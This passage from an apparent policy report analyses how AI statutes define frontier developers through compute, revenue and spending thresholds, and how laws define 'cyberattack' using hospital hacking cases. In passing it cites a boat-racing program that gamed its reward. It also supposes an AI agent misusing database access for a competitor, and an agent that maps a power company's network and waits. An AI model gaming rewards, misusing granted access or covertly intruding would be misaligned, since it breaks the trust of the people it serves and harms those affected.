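The original RAISE Act defined large developers by compute costs, so it would have covered this company. Michigan's bill would also cover it. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the company is an ordinary frontier developer and does not have to publish a safety framework, although its model may be as capable as one from a company with billions in sales. The exemption was meant for companies too small to handle the paperwork, but this company is large enough to handle it.

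The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by counting spending as well, but it joins the two tests with "and". Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the version of July 2026, has three tiers of developer:

- Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months, affiliates included. It must also register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
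- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. It must also retain a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety continuously.

The company with no product has easily spent enough to count as large, but it has too little revenue, so it stays in the bottom tier. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, used the states' 10^26 threshold but added a revenue test for every frontier developer. A company without revenue would therefore have had no duties as a frontier developer under that draft. Replacing "and" with "or" between the FRONTIER Act's spending and revenue tests would make the company with no product count as large, but it would also bring in any company that had trained a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue,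 even with modest AI spending.

SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, which creates a delay. If a company's sales jump from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it doesn't become a large developer until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act's three-year window reduces the effect of a single unusual year, but according to the summary, it also has no provision for a company that grows very quickly.

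The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The bill's summary mentions no power to lower them. The official could exempt companies as large training runs became routine, but couldn't use this power to bring in a smaller developer whose model turned out to be dangerous. The EU act gives the Commission more freedom to both amend the compute threshold as technology changes and designate particular models.

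#### How many companies are inside the lines?

Nobody has an exact count of frontier developers, partly because developers often keep their training compute secret. The Institute for Security and Technology (June 2026) put the number at "roughly five frontier labs". That figure describes the industry, not the number of companies that meet any statute's definition. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

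The number of companies above 10^26 operations could be somewhat higher than five, since a company can reach that threshold with a model that is no longer among the best. Most of those companies probably also exceed $500 million in revenue or belong to a group that does, because a training run of that size is expensive. California's middle category, for frontier developers that aren't large, may therefore have very few members. If so, giving them duties would burden few companies, and California gains little by making those duties so light.

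The EU's lower threshold covers more models. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, some of them from the same developers. The total can only have risen since, because a model stays above a fixed threshold even after better ones replace it.

### Would Anthropic's 10^25 line catch start-ups?

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The draft set its threshold at 10^25 operations. In a post, David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump White House on AI, wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces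 part of the post, which Sacks began by asking whether 10^25 was still the frontier.

Sacks has a point about the cost of compute. A processor that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 7 million hours to perform 10^25, so a company would rent thousands of them at once. At $2 an hour for each processor, this would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can pay. The same assumptions give $140 million for 10^26, which far fewer can afford. The speed and hourly price are round numbers, and the totals leave out salaries and failed experiments. Prices per operation have also tended to fall, which makes a fixed threshold easier to cross each year and is consistent with Sacks's "eventually".

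The objection is much weaker if the compute threshold comes with a money test. Four months before the leak, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the rules apply only to models above 10^25 operations from companies with over $500 million in AI-related revenue or over $1 billion in AI research and development spending. A start-up that had spent $14 million on a model and earned $20 million from it would be exempt. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the leaked draft as a translation of the company's framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But he also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Whether Sacks is right about small companies depends on whether the draft kept the money test.

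Cimino was mostly answering other critics, who thought the draft too weak. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied to a more general version of Sacks's complaint in August. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the regulations it has supported exempt companies below a revenue or spending threshold. That is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to burden its smaller rivals, at least for the June proposal. But Amodei gave it two months before the draft became public, so it doesn't show what the draft would do.

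A lower compute line doesn't always make a law broader. Consider a company that has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, has $100 million in revenue and spends $400 million a year on AI research. SB 53 already requires it to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Anthropic's June proposal would exempt it, despite the lower threshold, because it fails both money tests. The company with no product but $1.5 billion in spending would probably have the opposite experience, since the proposal joins its money tests with "or" and SB 53 looks only at revenue. (The published summary doesn't specify the period over which to count the $1 billion.)

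These differences would matter more if the federal definition replaced the state ones. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the leaked draft would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A company outside the federal definition might then have no duties under federal or state law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the provision on state laws because its wording was "not precise enough". Hashim and colleagues point out that the three federal bills of December leave stronger state laws in place, so California could still regulate companies that Congress had chosen not to regulate.

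### Whom does the White House's auditor deadline cover?

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress but has defined "frontier developer" less clearly. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a federal AI task force, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for "frontier developers" to hire external safety auditors. They give no threshold or list of companies for the term.

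If the task force means the term as California does, the deadline covers every company that has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations, even if the company has no revenue and has released no model. That would be broader than the audit requirements in Illinois's law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which apply only to large developers. The task force may instead mean the five or so companies that people in Washington usually have in mind, though it could have named them. The leading companies are covered on any of these readings and have less than four weeks to find an auditor. A company with modest sales and one model just above 10^26 operations has to decide whether to look for one too.

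## Where do compute and revenue lines fail, and what could replace them?

Lawmakers chose training compute partly because a developer can calculate it in advance and partly because it tracks capability to some extent. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, links the threshold in SB 53 to "scaling laws", the finding that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because it is detectable and quantifiable, suppliers can deny it to a buyer, and very few companies make the necessary chips.

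Hyperdimensional's essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* explains the appeal of compute thresholds by comparing them to the kilogram. States standardised weights and measures so that officials could make sense of trade, and compute thresholds similarly make AI "administratively legible".

Two engineers with a company's training records should reach about the same compute total, but outsiders rarely have those records. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's test scores. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the 500-billion-parameter model in the previous section, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, an error of that size could put the estimate anywhere from 5.5 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^26, so an outsider could not tell which side of California's line the model was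 on. Epoch AI had this difficulty with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4, which it thought had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations.

### Capability that the count leaves out

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose a company trains a 40-billion-parameter student on 20 trillion tokens, and runs a 500-billion-parameter teacher on all of those tokens to produce the answers the student learns to copy. The student's total training compute depends on whether the law counts the teacher's operations as well as the student's.

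| Operations counted | Total | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^24 | None |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 2.5 × 10^25 | EU |
| Both of these and training the teacher | 1.45 × 10^26 | EU and California |

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". A student model distilled from a teacher model is a new model, so California probably counts only the 4.8 × 10^24 operations used to train the student, even if it performs almost as well as its teacher.

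Curl warns that a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher model and distilling it into a smaller student model. This is only partly right, because the developer would still be a frontier developer and keep its duties for the teacher. But the student would need no transparency report, and the developer might not have to report an accident that involved only the student. A company that distils somebody else's model has no duties at all, since it has trained nothing above the threshold.

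Curl suggests that California may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. Taken literally, this would classify a hobbyist's small model as a frontier model if it had learned from a few thousand answers by a leading chatbot. New York's original RAISE Act avoided the problem by setting a minimum cost, which Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts at $5 million. At the previous section's round prices, the 40-billion-parameter student would cost about $7 million to train, so it would have counted as a frontier model. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), New York dropped its provision on distilled models in March 2026 when it adopted California's language.

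A model can also become more capable after training ends. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so much of their compute goes into each query and doesn't count towards the threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 operations to train, which would put them below even the EU's line.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model, which is 4% below California's threshold, has a 1% chance of writing a working exploit for a certain flaw, and a program can test each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller, but it requires no further training. In an essay on compute-based policy, Epoch AI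 notes that a model's abilities also depend heavily on the tools people connect to it, such as web search and coding environments. A developer can't calculate the effect of tools its customers haven't built yet.

Better training methods cause the same problem more slowly, because they reduce the compute developers need to reach a given level of ability. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to classify images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. Compute per dollar has historically doubled about every two years, which would explain a factor of roughly four, so most of the 200-fold fall must have come from other improvements. Language models could fall below the threshold even with slower gains. A competitor that matched the 500-billion-parameter model with just over a sixth less compute would stay outside SB 53 altogether.

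### How many models will cross the line?

Developers also keep increasing their training compute, which brings more models over a fixed threshold. When Joe Biden's executive order on AI introduced the 10^26 figure in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first known model to reach it, in February 2025, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the growth from trends in investment, hardware and the number of models developers release. Its middle scenario has about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (range about 10 to 80) and 235 by 2030 (range 61 to 528). These figures exclude models that companies never reveal, and they count several versions built on one training run as a single model. For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103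 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

The Center for Data Innovation calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. This exaggerates SB 53's burden on small companies, at least, because most of the law's requirements apply only above both the compute and revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But a large company with an ordinary model still has to write a full safety framework, and officials have to find the important documents among a growing number of routine ones.

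### Separating the model from the revenue

A revenue threshold can miss a model when one company trains it and another earns most of the money from it. Suppose a lab trains the 500-billion-parameter model and licenses it for $90 million a year to a partner that builds products on it with $3 billion in sales. The partner owns 40% of the lab but doesn't control it. The lab earns too little to be a large frontier developer under SB 53, and the partner earns enough but hasn't trained a frontier model. No company would have to publish a safety framework for the model, even if Californians used it every day.

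Companies can also divide the compute. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model. The first company has never trained a frontier model, and the second has used less than half the compute the definition requires, so the model has no frontier developer on the narrower reading of "the person has used". The EU would treat the second company as a provider, because it added more than a third of the original compute.

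Curl thinks SB 53 seems to require the broader reading, under which a company that modifies a model must count the compute already used on it toward its own total. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might count as a large frontier developer. But Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute went into Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor California could be sure. The narrower reading would exempt Airbnb, but also companies such as Cursor and Harvey, whose whole business is AI and which could build very capable products on downloaded models.

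Curl would count all the compute but cover only companies with "a substantial AI development business". This probably gives the right answer for Airbnb, but it replaces a number with wording that lawyers can dispute. For example, it is unclear whether a bank with 300 machine-learning engineers has such a business.

A company can also stop short of a threshold. Brookings reports a worry that SB 53 encourages companies to stay just below 10^26 operations or structure their business to avoid the $500 million revenue line. Nvidia has already responded to a numerical limit this way. After the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the company modified two of its best chips to comply and sold the new versions there. The government took a year to extend the restrictions to those versions.

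### When a proxy comes apart from its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, calls these failures "misspecification". The term comes from AI research, where a system is misspecified if its behaviour departs from what its designers wanted. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that it would collect them by finishing the race. The program scored higher by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly. A law is similarly misspecified when it relies on a proxy and its effects no longer serve its purpose.

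It is normal for a compute or revenue line to misclassify some developers, just as a speed limit applies to some drivers who could safely go faster. The line is misspecified when these errors defeat its purpose or do more harm than its simplicity is worth.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was so under-inclusive that it became useless. Congress expected people to copy music with digital tape recorders and wrote detailed rules for those machines, including a royalty on each one. The act's definitions excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover the player because it copied music from a hard drive. The court acknowledged that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

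Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011 with the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace the law.

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is American export control on supercomputers. The government wanted to keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and it used speed as the proxy, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 a supercomputer was any machine above 195 MTOPS. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three times in 2000, finally to 85,000, over 400 times the original figure. By then buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster faster than most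 supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work. The government still kept using MTOPS until 2006.

The article predicts that AI compute thresholds will become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive for much the same reasons. The comparison is imperfect because a compute threshold counts the whole training run, so a developer can't avoid it by using many small computers. But distillation, like clustering, gives people the capability that worries lawmakers without what the law measures, and moving the threshold doesn't help much.

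Whether a compute line has failed also depends on its purpose, and SB 53 has two. The act says that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, but its findings focus on catastrophic risk and accept that models behind the frontier may come to pose it. If the line is meant to follow the leaders, it fails when ordinary models cross it, and it hardly matters that models with last year's abilities can now be trained with less compute than the threshold. Those abilities matter as much as they did last year if the aim is to cover dangerous models, and a model isn't harmless just because 200 others have used as much compute.

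### Testing the alternatives

Three companies show how the replacements differ. The first is a distiller that trained the 40-billion-parameter student for $7 million and has almost no revenue. The second is the lab with a partner described above, which spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research. The third is a retailer with $2 billion in revenue and an AI budget of $200 million. In 2029 it trains a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, by then an ordinary amount, and uses it to answer shoppers' questions. A law aimed at dangerous models should cover the lab, and also the distiller if its student is nearly as capable as the teacher, but probably not the retailer.

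| Test | Distiller | Lab with a partner | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's "large frontier developer" | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| At least a tenth of the largest training run | Not covered | Covered at first | Not covered |
| Designation by name | Covered if officials notice it | Covered if designated | Not covered unless designated |

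#### Research spending

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed covering companies based on their AI research and development spending, rather than models based on their compute. Michigan's bill and Anthropic's June proposal both include spending tests. A company knows its budget in advance, and its accountants already check what it spends. A spending test also suits risks that don't come from one finished model, such as poor security or the use of unreleased models inside the company.

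As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, whereas $1 billion remains a lot of money but buys more capability each year. A spending line is therefore less likely than a compute line to cover retailers, and more likely to miss a small company with a dangerous model. Covering the distiller would require a threshold so low that it would also cover thousands of harmless companies. Companies could also argue over what counts as AI research, or move the spending. If the lab's partner supplied computing for free, the lab might report spending far less than $1 billion unless the law counted that computing at its market price.

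#### A line relative to the best models

A legislature could instead cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest training run to date. This would keep the category small. Epoch AI expects about 11 notable models a year to meet that threshold by 2030, although its scenarios range from 3 to 56.

The drawback is that a company's legal duties would depend on its competitors. When Grok 3 was the largest known model, the line would have been a tenth of its compute, or 4.6 × 10^25 operations, and the lab's model would have been well above it. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate the line would pass the lab's model in about seven and a half months, although the model would be no less dangerous. Defenders might have better tools by then, but the test doesn't measure that. A developer would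 also need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret.

To avoid the EU's heavier duties, a developer has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This relative test doesn't require rivals' compute figures, but the developer can't make the comparison until it has capability results.

#### Designation by name

An official can also designate which models or companies the law covers. Third Way notes that the European Commission can do this case by case for models below the EU's compute line. Designation is the only test in the table that can cover the distiller without also covering many harmless companies, and the only one that companies can't easily avoid through their corporate structure. Once an official has designated a company, it is clear that the law applies to it, without using a formula.

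Before then, though, the company can't predict the answer, and the official has to know that the model exists. A student model trained for $7 million might be on thousands of computers before anyone in government had examined it. The power to choose also brings back the risk of selective enforcement. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, but each takes time, and designation would be of little use unless the official acted quickly.

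#### Combined tests

Combining tests can reduce one kind of error while making the other worse. SB 53 requires a company to meet both the compute and revenue tests, which exempts small companies but also exempts the lab with a partner. Replacing the revenue test with one for "revenue or research spending" would cover the lab but still leave out the distiller. It also wouldn't change the result for the retailer, which already has enough revenue to meet the test.

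Tests can also work in sequence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats compute as a trigger for identifying models that might be dangerous enough to deserve closer scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations. Errors matter less at that stage because a model flagged by mistake only faces an extra check. Biden's executive order had a second trigger of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousand times lower than the main one. A separate threshold like this can catch specialised models that SB 53's definition of a foundation model leaves out.

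The EU's act comes closest to this arrangement, and it probably handles the three companies better than any other existing law. It would cover the lab, the retailer could argue for an exemption, and the Commission could designate the distiller if it found out in time. However, this approach creates administrative work. If 200 models exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, the Commission could face dozens of arguments about which ones are less capable than the leading models.

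#### A definition that changes with the technology

In August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation proposed replacing the fixed line with a "dynamic definition". Congress would tell the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address and update it regularly. The center would consult the private sector. Such a definition could cover the distiller and exempt the retailer because it would not depend on how much compute either company had used. Maldonado does not specify the capabilities or how to measure them, and a developer might not know until late in training whether its model had them.

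The proposal also conflates the two purposes in SB 53. Maldonado wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities and the category to remain "relatively small". The definition can do both while only a few models are dangerous. If distillation and better training methods give 100 companies the same dangerous capability, the centre will have to cover all of them or decide that the capability no longer counts towards the definition.

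### What has California asked?

The California Department of Technology invited public comment on SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" for its yearly review, to be submitted through an online form by 1 June 2026. In August, the register entry for the first report, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing.

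Under the act's three practical criteria, developers should be able to tell early whether they are covered, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, along with comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It must align with any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes.

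These factors favour something close to the present definitions. A fixed compute line makes it simple to tell early on whether a developer is covered, although outsiders struggle to check. A relative line does worse on all three practical criteria unless companies disclose their compute. Capability tests and designation usually identify developers too late. Research spending may be the strongest alternative, particularly if companies have to report it in audited accounts.

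The act also tasks the department with keeping the definition of "frontier model" at the frontier of AI development. A narrow reading of this lets the department recommend raising the compute threshold as ordinary models cross it, but gives it little reason to recommend covering a cheap student model that is dangerous and slightly behind the leaders. The department could respond that a student almost as capable as its teacher is at the frontier, whatever it cost to train.

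In September 2026, Newsom started a separate review. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he asked the Government Operations Agency for recommendations on independent audits, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a broader definition of critical safety incidents. He did not ask for changes to the three definitions of who and what the law covers, but the agency's answer may affect them. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommends that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies", with no compute or revenue threshold attached to the phrase. If legislators copied that phrase into a bill, the distiller would have to meet the standards, and the retailer might too, depending on whether a shop that has trained one model is an AI company.

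## What counts as a cyberattack?

Lawmakers who want to restrict hacking with AI can borrow from several older definitions. Under hacking statutes, the test is whether the intruder had permission. Under the law of war, whether an operation is an attack depends on how much harm it is expected to cause. Military planners count disrupting a computer as an attack, but not spying on it. A break-in that copies a hospital's records and changes nothing is therefore a crime under hacking statutes but not an attack under the other two definitions.

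### Entering without permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, lists separate offences and doesn't use the word "cyberattack". One offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information as a result. A thief who copies files without altering them commits this offence even though the computer still works. Another is damaging a computer, which includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. A third is threatening damage or a leak to extort money.

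In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether someone with a valid password can commit that first offence by using it for an improper reason. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000, as part of an FBI sting against him. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

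The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion interprets "access" as entering a system or a part of it, such as a folder. A person either is or isn't authorised to enter, and someone who is authorised doesn't commit the offence by having an improper motive. On the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a computer reserved for business would have broken federal law.

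The ruling matters for AI agents because they often work with valid logins. Suppose a company gives an agent a password to its customer database to answer queries, and the agent uses it to compile a customer list for a competitor. This probably isn't unauthorised access, even if it breaks other laws, because the company had given the agent access to the database.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether contracts and policies can too. The answer could decide a dispute over security testing. For example, a hospital might give a tester a staff account that can open the billing system, along with a letter that puts that system off limits. A tester who looks inside the system would violate the written limit without bypassing a technical one.

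The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime with more than 70 members, has a similar structure. Each member must make it a crime to access a computer system, intercept private transmissions, interfere with data or seriously hinder a system, if the person acts intentionally and "without right". The right can come from the owner or from the law, so a police search under a warrant need not be a crime. Members can narrow the access offence, for example to cases where the intruder gets past a security measure, so an intrusion that is a crime in one member state can be legal in another.

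### Violence, disruption and spying

The law of war has a much higher threshold. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a guide from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), starts from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, including a defensive one. An operation that consists only of code can count as violent because of its effects. The widely accepted test, which the centre's *Tallinn Manual* also uses, is whether one can reasonably expect the operation to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects.

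This test generally excludes a temporary loss of service, and it excludes espionage regardless of how valuable the secrets are. It suits rules about whom an army may target, because those rules apply to soldiers who are already fighting. A state legislature that adopted it for AI would leave out most cybercrime.

American military doctrine instead distinguishes attack from exploitation. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* recalls that lawyers in the late 1990s spoke of "computer network attack" and "computer network exploitation". Attack meant disrupting or destroying, and exploitation meant spying and preparing for later operations. The current terms are "cyberspace attack" and "cyberspace exploitation". The distinction affects who must approve an operation and who oversees it.

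The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, makes a civilian version of this distinction. A "Cyber Surveillance Operation" is unauthorised access whose main purpose is to collect information undetected. A "Cyber Effects Operation" manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data.

One intrusion can easily be both surveillance and an attack. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024) finds that military cyber operations inevitably overlap with intelligence collection, and the memorandum's surveillance category includes collecting information for a future effects operation. The category even includes temporary disruption that is essential to the spying and isn't meant to make anything unusable. An agent that entered a power company's network, mapped the controls and waited would still count as conducting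 surveillance. People worried about AI and power grids would want a law to apply well before the agent acted.

### Three wordings in the AI laws

The AI laws and bills that mention cyberattacks do so when defining the severe risks that developers must consider. They use three wordings and define only one of them.

| Law or bill | Wording | Defines "cyberattack"? |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 (a bill) | A cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" | No |
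| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | A model carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | No |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Much the same as California's | Yes: unauthorised access that impairs integrity or availability |

Neither the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) nor SB 53 lists "cyberattack" among its definitions. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (disclose.io, 2026) compared ten measures in seven states and found that only Connecticut defines the word. New Jersey's bill doesn't use it and refers instead to crimes that a model commits autonomously.

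If a statute does not define "cyberattack", a court applying it would look at ordinary usage, dictionaries and related statutes. Ordinary usage is inconsistent, and so are the related statutes. The court could reasonably borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but would then have to choose between the offence of obtaining information and the offence of causing damage.

The wordings also differ on what the model has to do. If a model gives a criminal an exploit and the criminal runs it, the model has "assisted" under Michigan's bill, but the event falls outside California's wording because the model hasn't carried out anything without human oversight. Both wordings cover a model that breaks into a network on its own.

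The phrase "assisted by" has almost no lower limit. A model that translated a gang's ransom note, or explained an error message to one of the gang's programmers, assisted the attack. Under Michigan's bill, however, harm that another person inflicts counts only if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely. Translating a ransom note probably wouldn't meet that test.

California's wording has the opposite fault. Read literally, it doesn't require a developer to plan for a criminal who directs a model step by step to shut down a power grid, because the criminal is a human supervising the model. Legislators may have reasoned that a human attacker is already guilty of a crime, whereas there is nobody obvious to prosecute when a model acts alone. But the blackout would do the same harm in either case, and the developer's safeguards could matter just as much.

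How much supervision counts as "meaningful" is also unclear. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* recounts Anthropic's November 2025 report that a China-linked group had used Claude for a sophisticated spying campaign with minimal human input. If that input consisted of choosing the victims, it was meaningful even though it was brief.

### Six cases

The hospital from earlier in the report can supply a set of test cases:

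- A stranger's program sends messages to the hospital's internet-facing computers to see which ones respond, without entering any of them. Security workers call this a scan.
- The hospital hires a company whose AI agent breaks into its network overnight, with nobody watching, to find weaknesses.
- An intruder copies the patient records and changes nothing.
- A gang uses ransomware, which encrypts the hospital's files so that nobody can open them until it pays.
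- The hospital's contractor hacks back, breaking into the gang's server to delete the stolen records.
- The US Department of Justice orders a private company to disable the gang's server, which is in another country.

The table shows whether each case is an offence or an attack under each definition. The law-of-war column assumes an armed conflict, since the term applies only during one. The last two columns cover only the meaning of "cyberattack", not the model's role or the amount of harm.

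| Case | CFAA | Budapest Convention | Law of war | US military split | Connecticut | California and Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested scan | Probably not | No | No | Spying at most | No | Probably not |
| Authorised test by an agent | No | No | No | Neither | No | Probably not |
| Data copied, no damage | Yes | Yes | No | Spying | Probably not | Unclear |
| Ransomware | Yes | Yes | If injury or damage is likely | Attack | Yes | Yes |
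| Hacking back | Yes | Yes, unless national law gives a defence | Probably not | Attack | Yes | Probably |
| Government-ordered disruption | Exempt, if contractors qualify | Depends on whose law applies | Usually not | Attack | Yes, with an exclusion | Probably |

Ransomware is the only case that every hacking and AI law in the table clearly covers. Legislators who picture ransomware when they write "cyberattack" may not notice that the word needs defining.

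A scan that only checks which entry points computers have probably isn't an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because the Supreme Court equated access with entry in *Van Buren*. It could become an offence if the sender was preparing a break-in, since the act also punishes attempts, or if the sender deliberately sent so much traffic that the computers failed.

Whether the authorised test counts as a cyberattack is more contested under California's wording. As disclose.io points out, an agent testing a network overnight has no meaningful human oversight, so it meets the first half of the wording, and the text doesn't mention the owner's permission. A court would probably still find that a break-in the owner has paid for isn't an attack. But testers themselves talk about "simulated attacks", and no court has ruled on the question, so a developer's lawyer can't rely on that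 outcome when deciding what a model may do. Under Connecticut's definition, the test isn't an attack as long as the agent stays within the permission it received.

Hacking back is unauthorized under every permission-based definition because the gang hasn't agreed to let anybody into its server. The hospital's claim to the records doesn't change this, because impairing the availability of data is enough under both the CFAA and Connecticut's act, and neither limits this to data that the computer's owner holds lawfully. Victims can easily misidentify the attacker, for example when the stolen files are on another victim's server, which is partly why Congress has twice declined to amend the CFAA to permit hacking back.

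### Does Connecticut leave out stolen data?

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines a cyberattack as an act that both involves access without authorisation, or beyond it, and impairs the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Security specialists usually include confidentiality among the things to protect, but the definition doesn't mention it, although copying a file breaches it.

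The second condition closely follows the CFAA's definition of damage, so federal cases can help interpret it. In *Van Buren*, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that the sergeant's search did not impair the "integrity or availability" of data. Unlike an intruder, Van Buren had a valid login, but that difference affects only the first condition, because a file remains just as complete and available no matter who copies it.

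Two arguments support the other side. In *Shurgard v. Safeguard* (2000), a federal trial court in Washington State took "integrity" to include keeping data in a protected state, which would make almost any theft of secrets an impairment. That reading is hard to reconcile with the remark in *Van Buren*. The better argument is that intruders often create accounts, install software or alter logs to hide what they did, and any of these changes could impair a system's integrity. But an intruder who simply logs in with a stolen password may change nothing of importance.

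Data theft alone probably isn't a cyberattack under Connecticut's act, but another clause covers some of it. That clause applies when a model acts without oversight and its conduct would be theft or extortion if a human did it. If such a model copies a hospital's records and threatens to publish them unless the hospital pays, that looks like extortion, even if the model encrypts no files. A model that copied a drug company's formulas might be committing theft, and the act's definition of covered property includes intangible property.

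The theft clause has a weakness that predates the AI laws. *Van Buren* notes that Congress passed the first federal computer-crime statute after it became clear that ordinary theft law dealt badly with crimes that don't deprive owners of their property in the usual sense. A drug company whose formulas are copied, for example, still has them. Patient records fit the clause even less well, because it isn't obvious that a medical history is anybody's property. A model that copied millions of patient records and told no one might be committing neither a cyberattack nor a theft.

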